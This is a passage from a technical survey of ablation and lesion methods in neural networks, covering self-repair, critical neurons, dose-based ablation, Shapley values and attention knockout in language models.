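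They also removed whole filters, the pattern detectors that a convolutional layer slides across an image. In all but one comparison, this did more harm than removing the same share of scattered connections. In the second to fifth layers, accuracy held up at first as scattered connections were removed, then dropped steeply, which suggests that each filter has redundant inputs. When whole filters were removed from these layers, accuracy fell in nearly a straight line, as if each filter supplied something the others didn't. In the first layer, removing 30% of the filters reduced performance by over 70%, and removing half reduced it by over 95%.

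These interpretations are plausible, but a curve's shape doesn't identify its cause. Removing units from the output layer also gives a straight line, simply because the network can no longer predict the corresponding classes. Cheney and colleagues used this result to check their code.

A tester also can't predict how accuracy will fall as lesions grow by adding up the effects of single lesions. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed single units and pairs of units from a digit classifier whose first hidden layer had 20 units. The most harmful single removal lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, while removing any one of four other units had little effect. Removing some pairs lowered accuracy by more than the two single removals combined, because either unit could compensate for the loss of the other.

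Average accuracy can also hide improvements in individual classes. Removing one unit lowered the same network's overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised its accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Meyes and colleagues saw similar gains for some classes in VGG-19, a much larger network, after removing groups of similar filters that made up 1, 5, 10 or 25% of a layer. Two of VGG-19's deep layers were far more sensitive than the rest, so the first layer isn't always the most sensitive.

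They then retrained damaged copies of VGG-19. A network that had lost a quarter of the filters in either sensitive layer needed only one pass through the training data to recover to within a percentage point of its original top-five accuracy. Even with about 80% of a layer's filters gone, it recovered to within four points. A damage curve should therefore be measured immediately after the lesion, before any retraining, or it will reflect how well the network can relearn.

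A network's performance holds up best when the least useful parts are removed first, as people do when they prune a network to make it smaller. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) found that most of BERT's heads contribute little and showed that some layers could work with only one head. In translation models, removing the heads that read the source text during translation did more harm than removing those that operate within one text. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers (2019) pointed out that the single-head finding was an oracle result, meaning that it relied on knowing which head would do best. A layer that keeps a random head may do much worse.

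### Weight lesions in five language models

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, the largest of these studies on language models, covers five versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, all with about a billion weights. Each lesion damaged one weight matrix in one layer, at a severity of 25, 50, 75 or 100%. In an attention block, the query and key matrices determine where each head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. In a feed-forward block, the gate and up matrices compute the neurons' activations, and the down matrix converts them into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream.

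After each of 2,528 lesions, the model responded to 20 prompts, such as describing a happy childhood memory, repeating the word "catastrophe" or saying whether people cut grass with an axe. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, checked each response for 21 symptoms from the Text Aphasia Battery, a checklist adapted from a clinical test. This produced 112,426 scored outputs, or 44,527 without duplicates.

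Feed-forward lesions caused symptoms slightly more often than attention lesions, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of responses compared with 56.8%. Feed-forward lesions led more often to vague content, short or formulaic answers and drifting off topic, while attention lesions produced proportionally more malformed words and halting, broken-off phrases.

To compare the two profiles, Roll and colleagues calculated the distance between them:

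d = √(Σₖ (fₖ − aₖ)²)

Here fₖ and aₖ are the rates of symptom k after feed-forward and attention lesions to the same layer, at the same severity. The distance calculated from the average difference was 3.73 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), rising to 8.05 when the lesion removed the whole matrix. The first figure is about as large as the effect of moving up one step in severity, and is far too small to diagnose individual lesions. Given a single profile from a model it had not seen, a classifier correctly identified the type of damaged block 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

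The evidence that different kinds of damage produce different symptoms is stronger than the evidence for which symptoms each kind produces. When a second language model rescored a sample of responses, the distance between key-matrix and feed-forward lesions was similar, but the differences in individual symptoms tended to be in the opposite direction. Most conditions also had only one random mask. In a follow-up with three masks at 75% severity, the average distance between key and feed-forward lesions was 0.173, compared with 0.135 between different masks on the same matrix. The 100% lesions don't depend on the choice of mask.

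Intact models also showed many of the symptoms. On prompts asking for connected text, the average rate for repetition, stock phrases and going off topic was 33.4% in lesioned models and 32.3% in intact ones. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. Subtracting the intact rates hardly changed the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage, but the raw rates are a poor measure of how much harm a lesion did.

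The checklist also missed some severe failures. In one control experiment on Gemma, Roll and colleagues zeroed the key matrices in the first 13 layers, which made the average response 89% shorter. Zeroing the same number of randomly scattered weights did not shorten responses. Yet a scorer using the checklist found at least one symptom in 80% of responses after the concentrated lesion and 83% after the scattered one. Simple measures such as response length and the number of different words help guard against such misses.

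Symptoms also depended on the depth of the lesion. Among the more severe lesions, missing function words and very short sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and most problems of meaning came from damage to the first half of the network. Malformed words and false starts peaked about 60% of the way through. Lesions deeper than about 70% of the way through had almost no effect on any symptom. Because the study scaled each symptom separately, these peaks don't indicate how common each symptom was. Sound-related symptoms such as malformed words had an average rate of only 0.2%, so the evidence for their peak is weaker than it looks.

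In Qwen2.5-7B, a model about seven times larger, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and damaging pairs of components produced very few. Lesions across several layers again had different effects on gate and key weights. With 25% of the gate weights removed, 41% of responses contained repetition loops, compared with 2% for the key weights. One matrix in one layer is a smaller share of a larger model, so it is hard to say whether the 7B model tolerates damage better or received proportionally less damage.

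### Why lesioned models don't have aphasia

Roll and colleagues use clinical terms but warn against reading them clinically. For example, a "phonemic paraphasia" in their data is a malformed word in a text. It is not evidence of a problem in planning speech sounds, since the model doesn't speak.

The comparison with people supports this caution. The study scored 6,000 speech samples, mostly from people with aphasia, using the same checklist. The meaning was unclear in 45.2% of these samples and 14.4% of the models' outputs, while repetition loops appeared in 10.9% of the speech samples and 43.4% of the outputs. Symptoms also clustered together much more in people than in models. In a smaller set that speech-language pathologists had marked, 50 of 306 human samples fitted the pattern of a classical aphasia syndrome, and none of the 255 model samples did.

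Damage to key matrices produced a profile similar to that of anomic aphasia, in which people struggle to find words (cosine similarity 0.81). But the same profile also had a similarity of 0.70 to speakers without aphasia. This limits what the earlier searches for aphasia-like lesions can show, because a model can match one diagnosis better than another and still be unlike any patient.

### Searching for the most damaging neurons

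None of these experiments tried to find the worst possible lesion. Qin and colleagues did, in 21 language models with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Their search has two stages:

1. Add random noise to the embeddings of a short text 100 times, and rank all neurons by how much their activations change on average.
2. Set the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on, until perplexity is ten times its normal value.

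The number of neurons needed ranged from 3 to 45, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-72B, silencing three neurons raised perplexity from 10.23 to about 22,400, and the model scored zero on all seven benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. Asked for the capital of France, it produced a jumble of symbols and unrelated characters. Its perplexity rose by a little over three orders of magnitude. The paper's abstract links this model to a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude, but that figure is for Gemma-7B.

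Qin and colleagues count over 1.1 billion neurons in the 72B model, far more than the usual definition would give. A typical 7B model has about 350,000 neurons in its feed-forward blocks. Three neurons are a tiny share by either count. Most of the critical "neurons" are outputs of a down matrix rather than hidden units in the usual sense. Each is one of the numbers that a feed-forward block adds to the residual stream.

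In Llama-3.2-1B, the search found four critical neurons. Silencing any one of them left perplexity below 19, and silencing any three left it below 25. Silencing all four caused a sudden collapse, raising perplexity to about 1.6 million, much worse than guessing at random among 100,000 tokens.

It isn't clear what the critical neurons contribute. In Llama-3.3-70B, Qin and colleagues multiplied the activations of all seven critical neurons by different factors:

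| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |

Reversing the neurons' signs did far less harm than silencing them. This suggests that the network depends mainly on these activations being large, and less on their exact values. If so, the collapse may reflect the network's reliance on a few large, steady signals more than the location of its language abilities. Mean ablation would be a good test because it would keep the activations at their usual size.

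Models also seem to differ greatly in how concentrated their weak points are. In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) tested two 7B models that describe images. LLaVA collapsed after losing either five gate neurons or four outputs of the down matrices. The same ones were critical for all ten kinds of object in the test, and they lay in the second and second-to-last layers. InstructBLIP collapsed only after losing between 1,200 and 10,600 gate neurons, depending on the kind of object.

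The search method may explain part of this gap. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone, but ranked InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by gradient and removed them 100 at a time. They acknowledge that the sets may not be minimal, so a better ranking might need far fewer than 1,200 neurons.

Silencing the first four gate neurons in LLaVA left perplexity steady, but a score for how well the descriptions matched the images fell from 31 to 21, about the level of a random pairing. Meaningless strings also began to appear in the text. Silencing a fifth neuron then raised perplexity several thousandfold. A collapse that looks sudden on one measure can thus be a gradual decline on another. Damaging the parts that process images also stopped the descriptions from matching the pictures, but it raised perplexity only a few-fold.

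### Why random lesions miss the worst case

Suppose a network collapses only if it loses all of k critical neurons, and a random lesion removes each neuron independently with probability p. The chance that the lesion removes all k is:

P(collapse) = pᵏ

With three critical neurons and a lesion of 1% of all neurons, this is 0.01³, or one in a million. A tester would need about three million random lesions for a 95% chance of seeing even one collapse. Most studies use between 3 and 100 per condition. For three critical neurons, the chances at higher severities are:

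| Neurons removed | Chance that one lesion hits all three | Chance that at least one of ten lesions does |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 25% | 1.6% | 15% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 74% |

A single random lesion must remove about 80% of the neurons before it is more likely than not to hit all three, and by then the network may well have failed for other reasons. The tester could not tell that removing those three neurons alone would have been enough to make it fail.

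The calculation assumes that the model fails only when all three neurons are removed. If removing any one of them were enough, a random 1% lesion would cause failure with probability 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, and a hundred such lesions would probably reveal the problem. Qin and colleagues' tests support this assumption in two models. They removed every subset of the four critical neurons and found that the models failed only when all four were gone.

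Their own random baseline shows the difficulty. In three models with 70 to 72 billion weights, silencing up to 1,000 random neurons raised perplexity only gradually, on average over ten trials. They count 1.1 billion neurons, so the chance that 1,000 random ones include a particular three is less than one in a billion billion. The increase was therefore almost guaranteed to be gradual, whether or not the critical neurons existed. Lu and colleagues excluded the critical neurons from their random controls altogether. Such controls show that the critical neurons are special, but not how the network responds to random damage in general.

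Randomly masking individual weights is even less likely to reveal these neurons. A neuron usually adds up thousands of weighted inputs, so removing half of its weights roughly halves its activation, unless a few large weights dominate the sum. In Llama-3.3-70B, halving all the critical activations was nearly harmless. Lesions confined to one layer also can't remove a critical set that spans several layers, as LLaVA's does. Roll and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, so a study of gradual, single-layer damage included a model that is destroyed by the joint loss of four neurons.

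Random lesions remain the right test for random damage, such as scattered hardware faults. If n independent random lesions cause no collapse, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of collapse from such a lesion is below about 3/n, or 1% when n is 300. This limit applies only to random lesions of the same kind and severity, not to damage by an attacker who can choose which neurons to silence.

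A tester has to search for the worst-case lesion, and a failure to find a damaging one is only as convincing as the search method. When Qin and colleagues ranked neurons by sensitivity to noise, they needed to silence only three to seven to do serious harm. When they ranked neurons by gradient instead, silencing the top 1,000 did only modest harm to the same three models. A tester who had tried only the gradient ranking would have wrongly concluded that these models tolerate targeted damage well.

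## When other components compensate for a lesion

Silencing any three of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B did little harm, but silencing all four destroyed the model. Single lesions can miss a model's dependence on a group of neurons because the rest of the network makes up for the loss.

### Necessary and sufficient components

Suppose a network decides whether a film review is positive. Two components each add 2 to a score when the review is positive and 0 when it is negative. The network then subtracts 1 and answers "positive" if the result is above zero. A tester can set a component to zero or patch it with its value from the other review:

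| Review | Intervention | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | None | 3 | Positive |
| Positive | One component set to zero | 1 | Positive |
| Positive | Both components set to zero | −1 | Negative |
| Negative | None | −1 | Negative |
| Negative | One component patched from the positive review | 1 | Positive |

Removing either component alone doesn't change the answer on the positive review, so neither is necessary there, but each is sufficient to flip the answer on the negative review. Only removing both together shows that the network needs at least one of them.

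If the network subtracted 3 instead, the two reviews would score 1 and −3. Removing one component from the positive review or patching one into the negative review would then give −1, so each component would be necessary but not sufficient.

In both versions of this network, the remaining component adds 2 before and after the lesion, which is redundancy rather than self-repair. A graded measure can detect this redundancy because the score in the first version falls from 3 to 1, even though the answer stays the same. In self-repair, the other components' contributions change after the lesion. If the remaining component's contribution rose from 2 to 3.5, the score would fall only to 2.5, and even the graded measure would understate what the missing component had been adding.

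### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, works out what the two tests measure in an idealised network. Each component adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, with a strength that depends on the input, and the decision depends on whether a linear score is above or below zero. Let αᵢ(x) be the strength of component i on input x, and let βᵢ be the amount that one unit of its direction adds to the score. A tester runs input B and takes the patch from input A. The score on B then changes by:

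- patching component i: βᵢδᵢ, where δᵢ = αᵢ(A) − αᵢ(B)
- ablating component i: −βᵢαᵢ(B)

Patching measures how much a component's strength differs between two inputs, while ablation measures its strength on one of them. By the dissociation theorem, neither quantity limits the other. A component with a strength of 5 on both inputs has no effect when patched, but ablating it could change the answer.

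To show the opposite case, Khemais constructs a network in which patching any one component flips the answer but ablating any one does not. The network has three components with β = 1, each with a strength of 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, and its score on B is −1. Patching one component adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating one adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5. Ablating all three adds 1.5, which also flips the answer.

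The other components in this model never react to a lesion, so ablation can make a component look dispensable even when there is no self-repair. This assumption holds only approximately in real networks.

Khemais also looked for the disagreement between patching and ablation in small transformers trained to look up a value by its key. A marker told the network whether the key appeared normally or in a fixed code. In one network, patching the output of the first feed-forward block from one format into the other changed the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs. After Khemais ablated the weights behind that output, the network still answered 57% of queries correctly. Nearly all the errors came from treating a coded key as a normal one, so the ablation had damaged the decoding but not the lookup. The block is sufficient under patching but not strictly necessary, although the 43% error rate after ablation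 is substantial. The search found no other sufficient site, so it is unclear what kept the remaining answers correct.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Researchers first noticed self-repair in a language model while tracing how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Ann handed the book to". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identifies several groups of attention heads involved in predicting "Tom". Some detect that "Ann" has occurred twice. Others use this to reduce the attention that the name mover heads give to "Ann". The name mover heads attend to "Tom" instead and raise its logit. Another group, the negative name movers, lowers the same logit. The paper speculates that this limits the model's loss when it is wrong.

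The model also has backup name mover heads, which don't normally copy the remaining name to the output but do so when the regular name movers are ablated. A tester who ablated only the regular name movers would therefore underestimate how much those heads contribute in the intact model.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour across whole layers of a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because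 ablation can also disrupt later layers.

McGrath and colleagues found two ways that other components compensate for a lesion. In their examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the answer. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads. The second involves late feed-forward blocks, which often lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model. The researchers call this erasure. When they ablated an attention layer that promoted the token, these blocks lowered its logit less.

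Later layers compensated most strongly for ablated middle layers, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variation in how later layers responded. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, presumably because later layers depend on their output.

A lesion can have a total effect of zero for two reasons. Another component may replace the lost contribution, or a later component may have been cancelling that contribution before the lesion, so it never reached the output. To distinguish the two, a tester has to measure the later components' contributions before and after the lesion.

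The researchers who discovered backup heads suspected that dropout caused them. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required, although it might still encourage self-repair. They conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components and so favours networks that can cope with the loss.

### Several causes of self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

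In an experiment on Pythia-1B, researchers replaced each attention head's output with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens. For many heads, other components compensated for the ablation, an effect called self-repair. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, from restoring almost none of the correct token's lost logit to raising that logit above its original value. For some heads, the direct effect on a token did not predict how much damage ablating the head would do there. A statement such as "late heads are 70% repaired" would therefore be wrong for most individual predictions.

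Some of the repair happened where no later component could respond. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or feed-forward blocks after them, showed self-repair. The cause was the normalisation step before the unembedding, called LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. If an ablation shortens the stream, S falls to S′, and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer, the logit changes by:

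Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Here ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output.

Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. This effect also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the stream shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with values from other text, in 99% when they used its mean, and in every case when they used zero. They advise either avoiding zero ablation or holding S at its original value.

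Another part of the repair came from neurons that perform erasure. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that contributed most compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens studied, so a tester can't find the repair neurons once and ablate them along with the head on every prompt.

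Rushing and Nanda also suggest a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which many components refine a running guess at the next token and several can make the same refinement. Under this hypothesis, an early head that makes the refinement also writes a signal that it is complete. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head makes the refinement instead. As support, they note that the backup name movers move names on other text. The backup heads also do so on the original task when given the residual stream that the regular name movers normally read.

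Induction heads may be an exception, since Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that these heads don't seem to be repaired. If so, the small effect of removing one induction head from a model that has many would be due to plain redundancy, and a graded measure should detect most of the loss.

### Ablation as a dose

An ordinary ablation compares the network only before and after the intervention. If a later component contributes more afterwards, it may have switched on in response to the damage, or it may always respond in proportion to the signal it receives. Two measurements can't distinguish these possibilities, so in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) vary the size of the intervention.

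The study tested four instruction-tuned models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on classifying short statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact, such as "The Louvre is in Paris" and "The Louvre is in Rome". In each model, much of the verdict depended on a core of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's value with its value from the partner statement reduced the logit gap between the right and wrong verdicts by 53 to 57%.

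Let a be a core neuron's activation on the statement being tested, the clean activation, and let a′ be its activation on the partner. Their midpoint and difference are:

m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

Any replacement value v lies somewhere on the line through a and a′, so it can be written as v = m − (λ/2)Δ. Setting λ = 1 gives m − Δ/2, the clean activation. Setting λ = −1 gives the partner's activation, which is a full swap, and λ = 0 gives the midpoint, which favours neither verdict. Solving for λ gives the dose of any replacement:

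λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the clean activation is 3 and the partner's is 1. Then m = 2 and Δ = −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2. The tester meant to remove the signal but has instead reversed it and pushed it past a full swap.

If the clean activation is 1 and the partner's is 3, m is still 2 but Δ is +2, and zeroing gives a dose of +2. The ablation now strengthens the clean signal. The same pair of statements can produce both cases, depending on which statement the tester runs. The average dose over the two runs is 0, which looks like a clean removal even though neither run removed the signal cleanly.

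Replacing the neuron's activation with its average over a dataset has a related problem. With activations of 3 and 1 and a dataset average of 2.3, the dose is 0.3, fairly close to neutral. With activations of 2.1 and 1.9, the same average gives a dose of 3, because the formula divides by the small difference between the two activations. If the replacement value comes from another input, the dose depends on that input. In all these methods, the data determine the dose, so the tester can't choose it.

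### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how other parts of the network respond as the dose changes. They studied "directions", which are single neurons or similar small units that each write a fixed vector to the residual stream. Before applying any dose, they chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity.

To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, computed in a network with the mirror-image dose. The contribution is the resulting fall in the logit margin for the right verdict. A positive contribution supports the verdict and a negative one opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, they found that the contribution of direction r approximately follows a straight line:

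E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the direction depends on the core's signal. The constant "own" is the direction's contribution independent of that signal, with a separate value for each verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

For example, a counterweight with own = 2 and γ = −2 contributes 0 in the intact network, where λ = 1, so it looks inactive. It contributes 2 at the neutral dose and 4 after a full swap. Its contribution changes linearly with λ throughout, but an ordinary ablation would make it look like a backup that switches on when the core fails. In Gemma, the contribution of one real counterweight went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the core's signal weakened and reversed.

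Of 81 directions the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Among the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted new measurements at ±0.5 with a median error of 9% of each direction's range. The fit explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in these new measurements, depending on the model.

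On this evidence, Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components already oppose the lesioned component in the intact network, and that the lesion releases this opposition. The erasure neurons Rushing and Nanda found fit this account well, since a neuron that subtracts 0.7x has less to subtract once the head is gone. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name-moving task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the law. All seven were counterweights, so the backup heads' response may also be a release of opposition.

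The straight line is good evidence against a component that stays flat until the core fails and then switches on. It is weaker evidence for an exact linear law, because any smooth response looks straight over a short enough range. The response levels off past a full swap, so the law doesn't cover a zero ablation that lands at −2. The weights give some independent support, since how closely a direction's input weights match the core's output predicts the size of its slope (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but not its sign.

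The law's main limit is that it comes almost entirely from one task, a true-or-false verdict read at a single token. The ratio of 52 to 16 also may not hold for the whole network, because the directions were chosen for their recognisable truth words. Varying doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, but ordinary text has no natural partner input, so it is unclear how to define the dose there. The law also does not replace Rushing and Nanda's account of LayerNorm. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, but they swapped signals, which does not necessarily shorten the stream as deletion does.

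When inputs have partners, a tester can at least compute the dose of each planned ablation and report how much the doses vary. Replacing an activation with the midpoint of the pair's two activations, or swapping it fully for the partner's, keeps the dose constant across pairs.

### Lesioning several components at once

The most direct remedy for hidden redundancy is a joint lesion. It reveals the two-component network from the start of this section immediately, provided that the tester picks the right two components. In a larger network, the number of candidates grows quickly. For GPT-2 small, with 144 heads, a tester would need this many lesioned versions of the model:

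| Method | Lesioned versions |
|---|---|
| Each head alone | 144 |
| Every pair | 10,296 |
| Every set of three | 487,344 |
| Every possible set | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Testers can use less computation by ablating the most important heads first and then remeasuring the rest in the damaged model. Heads that matter much more than before are candidate backups. Ahmad and colleagues cite concurrent work that takes this approach. It needs fewer than 144 further lesions, but it finds backups only for heads the tester has already identified.

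A larger lesion may also cause a different error from a smaller one, rather than a worse version of the same error. In one of Khemais's lookup networks, deleting a single head made the network treat normal keys as coded 93% of the time, though it still handled coded keys well. Deleting both that head and its layer's feed-forward block reversed the error. The network then handled normal keys almost perfectly but read coded keys literally 98% of the time.

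### Sharing out the credit with Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, summarise a component's effect across many joint lesions. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compare them with single lesions. The procedure starts with every component removed and puts them back one at a time in a random order. Each component gets credit for the change in performance when it returns, and its Shapley value is the average credit over many orders:

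φᵢ = average of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of components already restored, and v is the network's performance with only those components. The values of all the components add up to the performance of the intact network.

In the film-review example, performance is 1 if the network labels the positive review correctly and 0 otherwise. Whichever component is restored first raises performance from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, whereas single lesions would give both a score of 0.

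In the version that subtracts 3, the network needs both components, so whichever is restored last gets the credit. Each again averages 0.5. A Shapley value can therefore show that a component matters, but not whether it is redundant or necessary. To determine that, a tester also needs the results of single lesions or a separate measure of how pairs interact.

Fakhar and Hilgetag tested a very small network that had evolved to play the arcade game *Space Invaders*. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 had little effect. Yet cutting only the connection from this neuron to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, even though silencing the neuron disables that connection too. The wrong signals from a neuron without its feedback loop may disrupt the network more than no signals at all.

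Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value. Single lesions and Shapley analysis also gave different results for which neurons hinder the network. Removing neuron 4 or −5 alone raised the score, while the Shapley analysis identified neuron −4 as a hindrance. In a few pairs, a second lesion restored performance that the first had disrupted, which neurologists call a paradoxical lesion effect.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions give biased results. That is fair if the aim is to describe how the components work together. But the intact network can lose neuron 0 with little harm, and a single lesion is still the better test of what one particular failure would do. The Shapley value averages over many states of damage, most of which may never occur.

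This averaging is also a practical problem for language models. When a component is restored in a random order, on average half of the others are still missing. A language model may produce nothing useful in that state, so many measurements would come from a network that has already failed. The method also takes a lot of compute. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders. For a model with 144 heads, that would mean running about 144,000 lesioned versions, each on the whole test set.

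Testers can reduce the work by grouping components. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to 150 brain areas and treats the rest of the brain as one more element, so that contributions from outside the chosen areas are still counted. A tester could similarly analyse 20 attention heads individually and treat all the others as one block.

### Restoring one component at a time

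Another approach starts from a lesion that works and restores its parts. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* does this with its sets of heads whose removal makes a model talk like a person with aphasia. Its search builds each lesion in three steps:

1. Remove each head alone and rank the heads by how likely a classifier then is to detect the target symptoms.
2. Remove heads together in that order until the classifier gives the target a probability above 50%.
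3. Put heads back, singly or in batches, as long as the probability stays above 50%.

Across 11 models, this produced 54 lesions that reached their target. Each lesion contained between 1 and 578 heads, for a total of 4,600. The study then restored one head at a time while keeping the rest of the lesion in place. The target symptoms disappeared in 4,484 of the 4,600 cases.

According to the study, this result comes largely from how the lesions were built, so it is weaker evidence than it looks for circuits in which nearly every head is essential. Pruning continued until restoring any further head would bring the probability down to 50% or less, and leaving out one head repeats that last check. Only the seven lesions that had not been fully pruned offered much of a new test. In these, 91 to 99% of the heads were needed.

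A lesion may have to include a particular head to change a behaviour, even though the network can produce that behaviour without the head. In the film-review network, the smallest lesion that changes the answer includes both components. Restoring either one brings back the original answer, so neither is necessary for it.

The study also tested the effect of restoring a head's normal output while the model read the prompt, but keeping the head switched off while the model wrote its answer. The pruning had not determined the result of this test in advance. Restoring all the heads in a lesion this way undid 53 of the 54 lesions, which shows that nearly all of them do their damage while the model reads. In the median lesion, 83% of the heads were each enough to undo the lesion when restored alone.

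But a lesion counted as undone whenever the classifier no longer found the target symptoms. The classifier labelled 80% of the answers from successful single-head restorations as machine-like scrambles and only 13% as normal speech, so most of these restorations had replaced one kind of failure with another. In a related experiment, removing a random direction from the residual stream undid 50 or 51 of the 54 lesions, so a tester can learn little about a particular head from seeing the symptoms disappear when it is restored.

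Counting correct answers gives a better picture of recovery. On 15 short questions testing comprehension and repetition, the intact models got a median of 8.5 right and the lesioned models 4. Restoring all the heads raised the median to 8. Restoring only the best single head raised it from 4 to 5.5, but the study tried only eight heads for each of the larger lesions, so it may have missed a more helpful one.

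## Blocking and redirecting attention

To test whether a model relies on one part of its input, such as a name or an image, a tester can keep all the attention heads and change only where they attend. Removing a head would stop everything it does. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, so just reading the weights, though easier, may not answer the question.

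### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace altered the attention weights in classifiers and found that the predictions often hardly changed. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this doesn't fully rule out attention as an explanation. The reply is reasonable, because several positions in a text may hold the same information. A model could then reach the same answer with different weights, and the weights it used would still describe how it got there. Later studies compare the weights with the effects of interventions to find out whether a model needs the information it attends to.

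Won (2026), in *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?*, tested whether the layers that receive more attention matter more to a detector of fake voice recordings. The detector combines 13 layers of a large speech model with hand-designed measurements of the voice and the recording channel. The measurements form six queries, and attention determines how much each query takes from each layer. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention step and recorded how much the error rate rose. For replayed recordings of real speech, removing layers with more attention tended to raise the error rate more (rank correlation 0.62, p = 0.03). For synthetic speech, the correlation was −0.28 (p = 0.35), which is indistinguishable from zero with only 13 layers.

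The attention pattern was very stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 between resampled sets of recordings, but stability does not guarantee that the weights track importance. The difference between the two kinds of fake speech probably depends on whether the detector benefited from the attention step. Removing the step's whole output raised the error rate from 2.00% to 2.76% on replayed speech but lowered it from 2.19% to 1.52% on synthetic speech.

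Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, found a similar gap between attention and effect in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of numbers. Two of the three heads in its first layer had equally concentrated attention. On a simple arithmetic task, ablating one of these two had a larger effect than ablating any other head in the network, while ablating the second had almost no effect.

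### How a knockout works

To set up an attention knockout, the tester decides which positions will lose access, which positions they can no longer attend to, and in which layers. The tester then adds a bias B to the head's scores s before the softmax converts them into weights:

a(i, j) = exp(s(i, j) + B(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k) + B(i, k))

B is minus infinity for a blocked connection and 0 for all others. Since the exponential of minus infinity is 0, the blocked connection gets a weight of 0. The remaining weights still have to add up to 1, so they grow.

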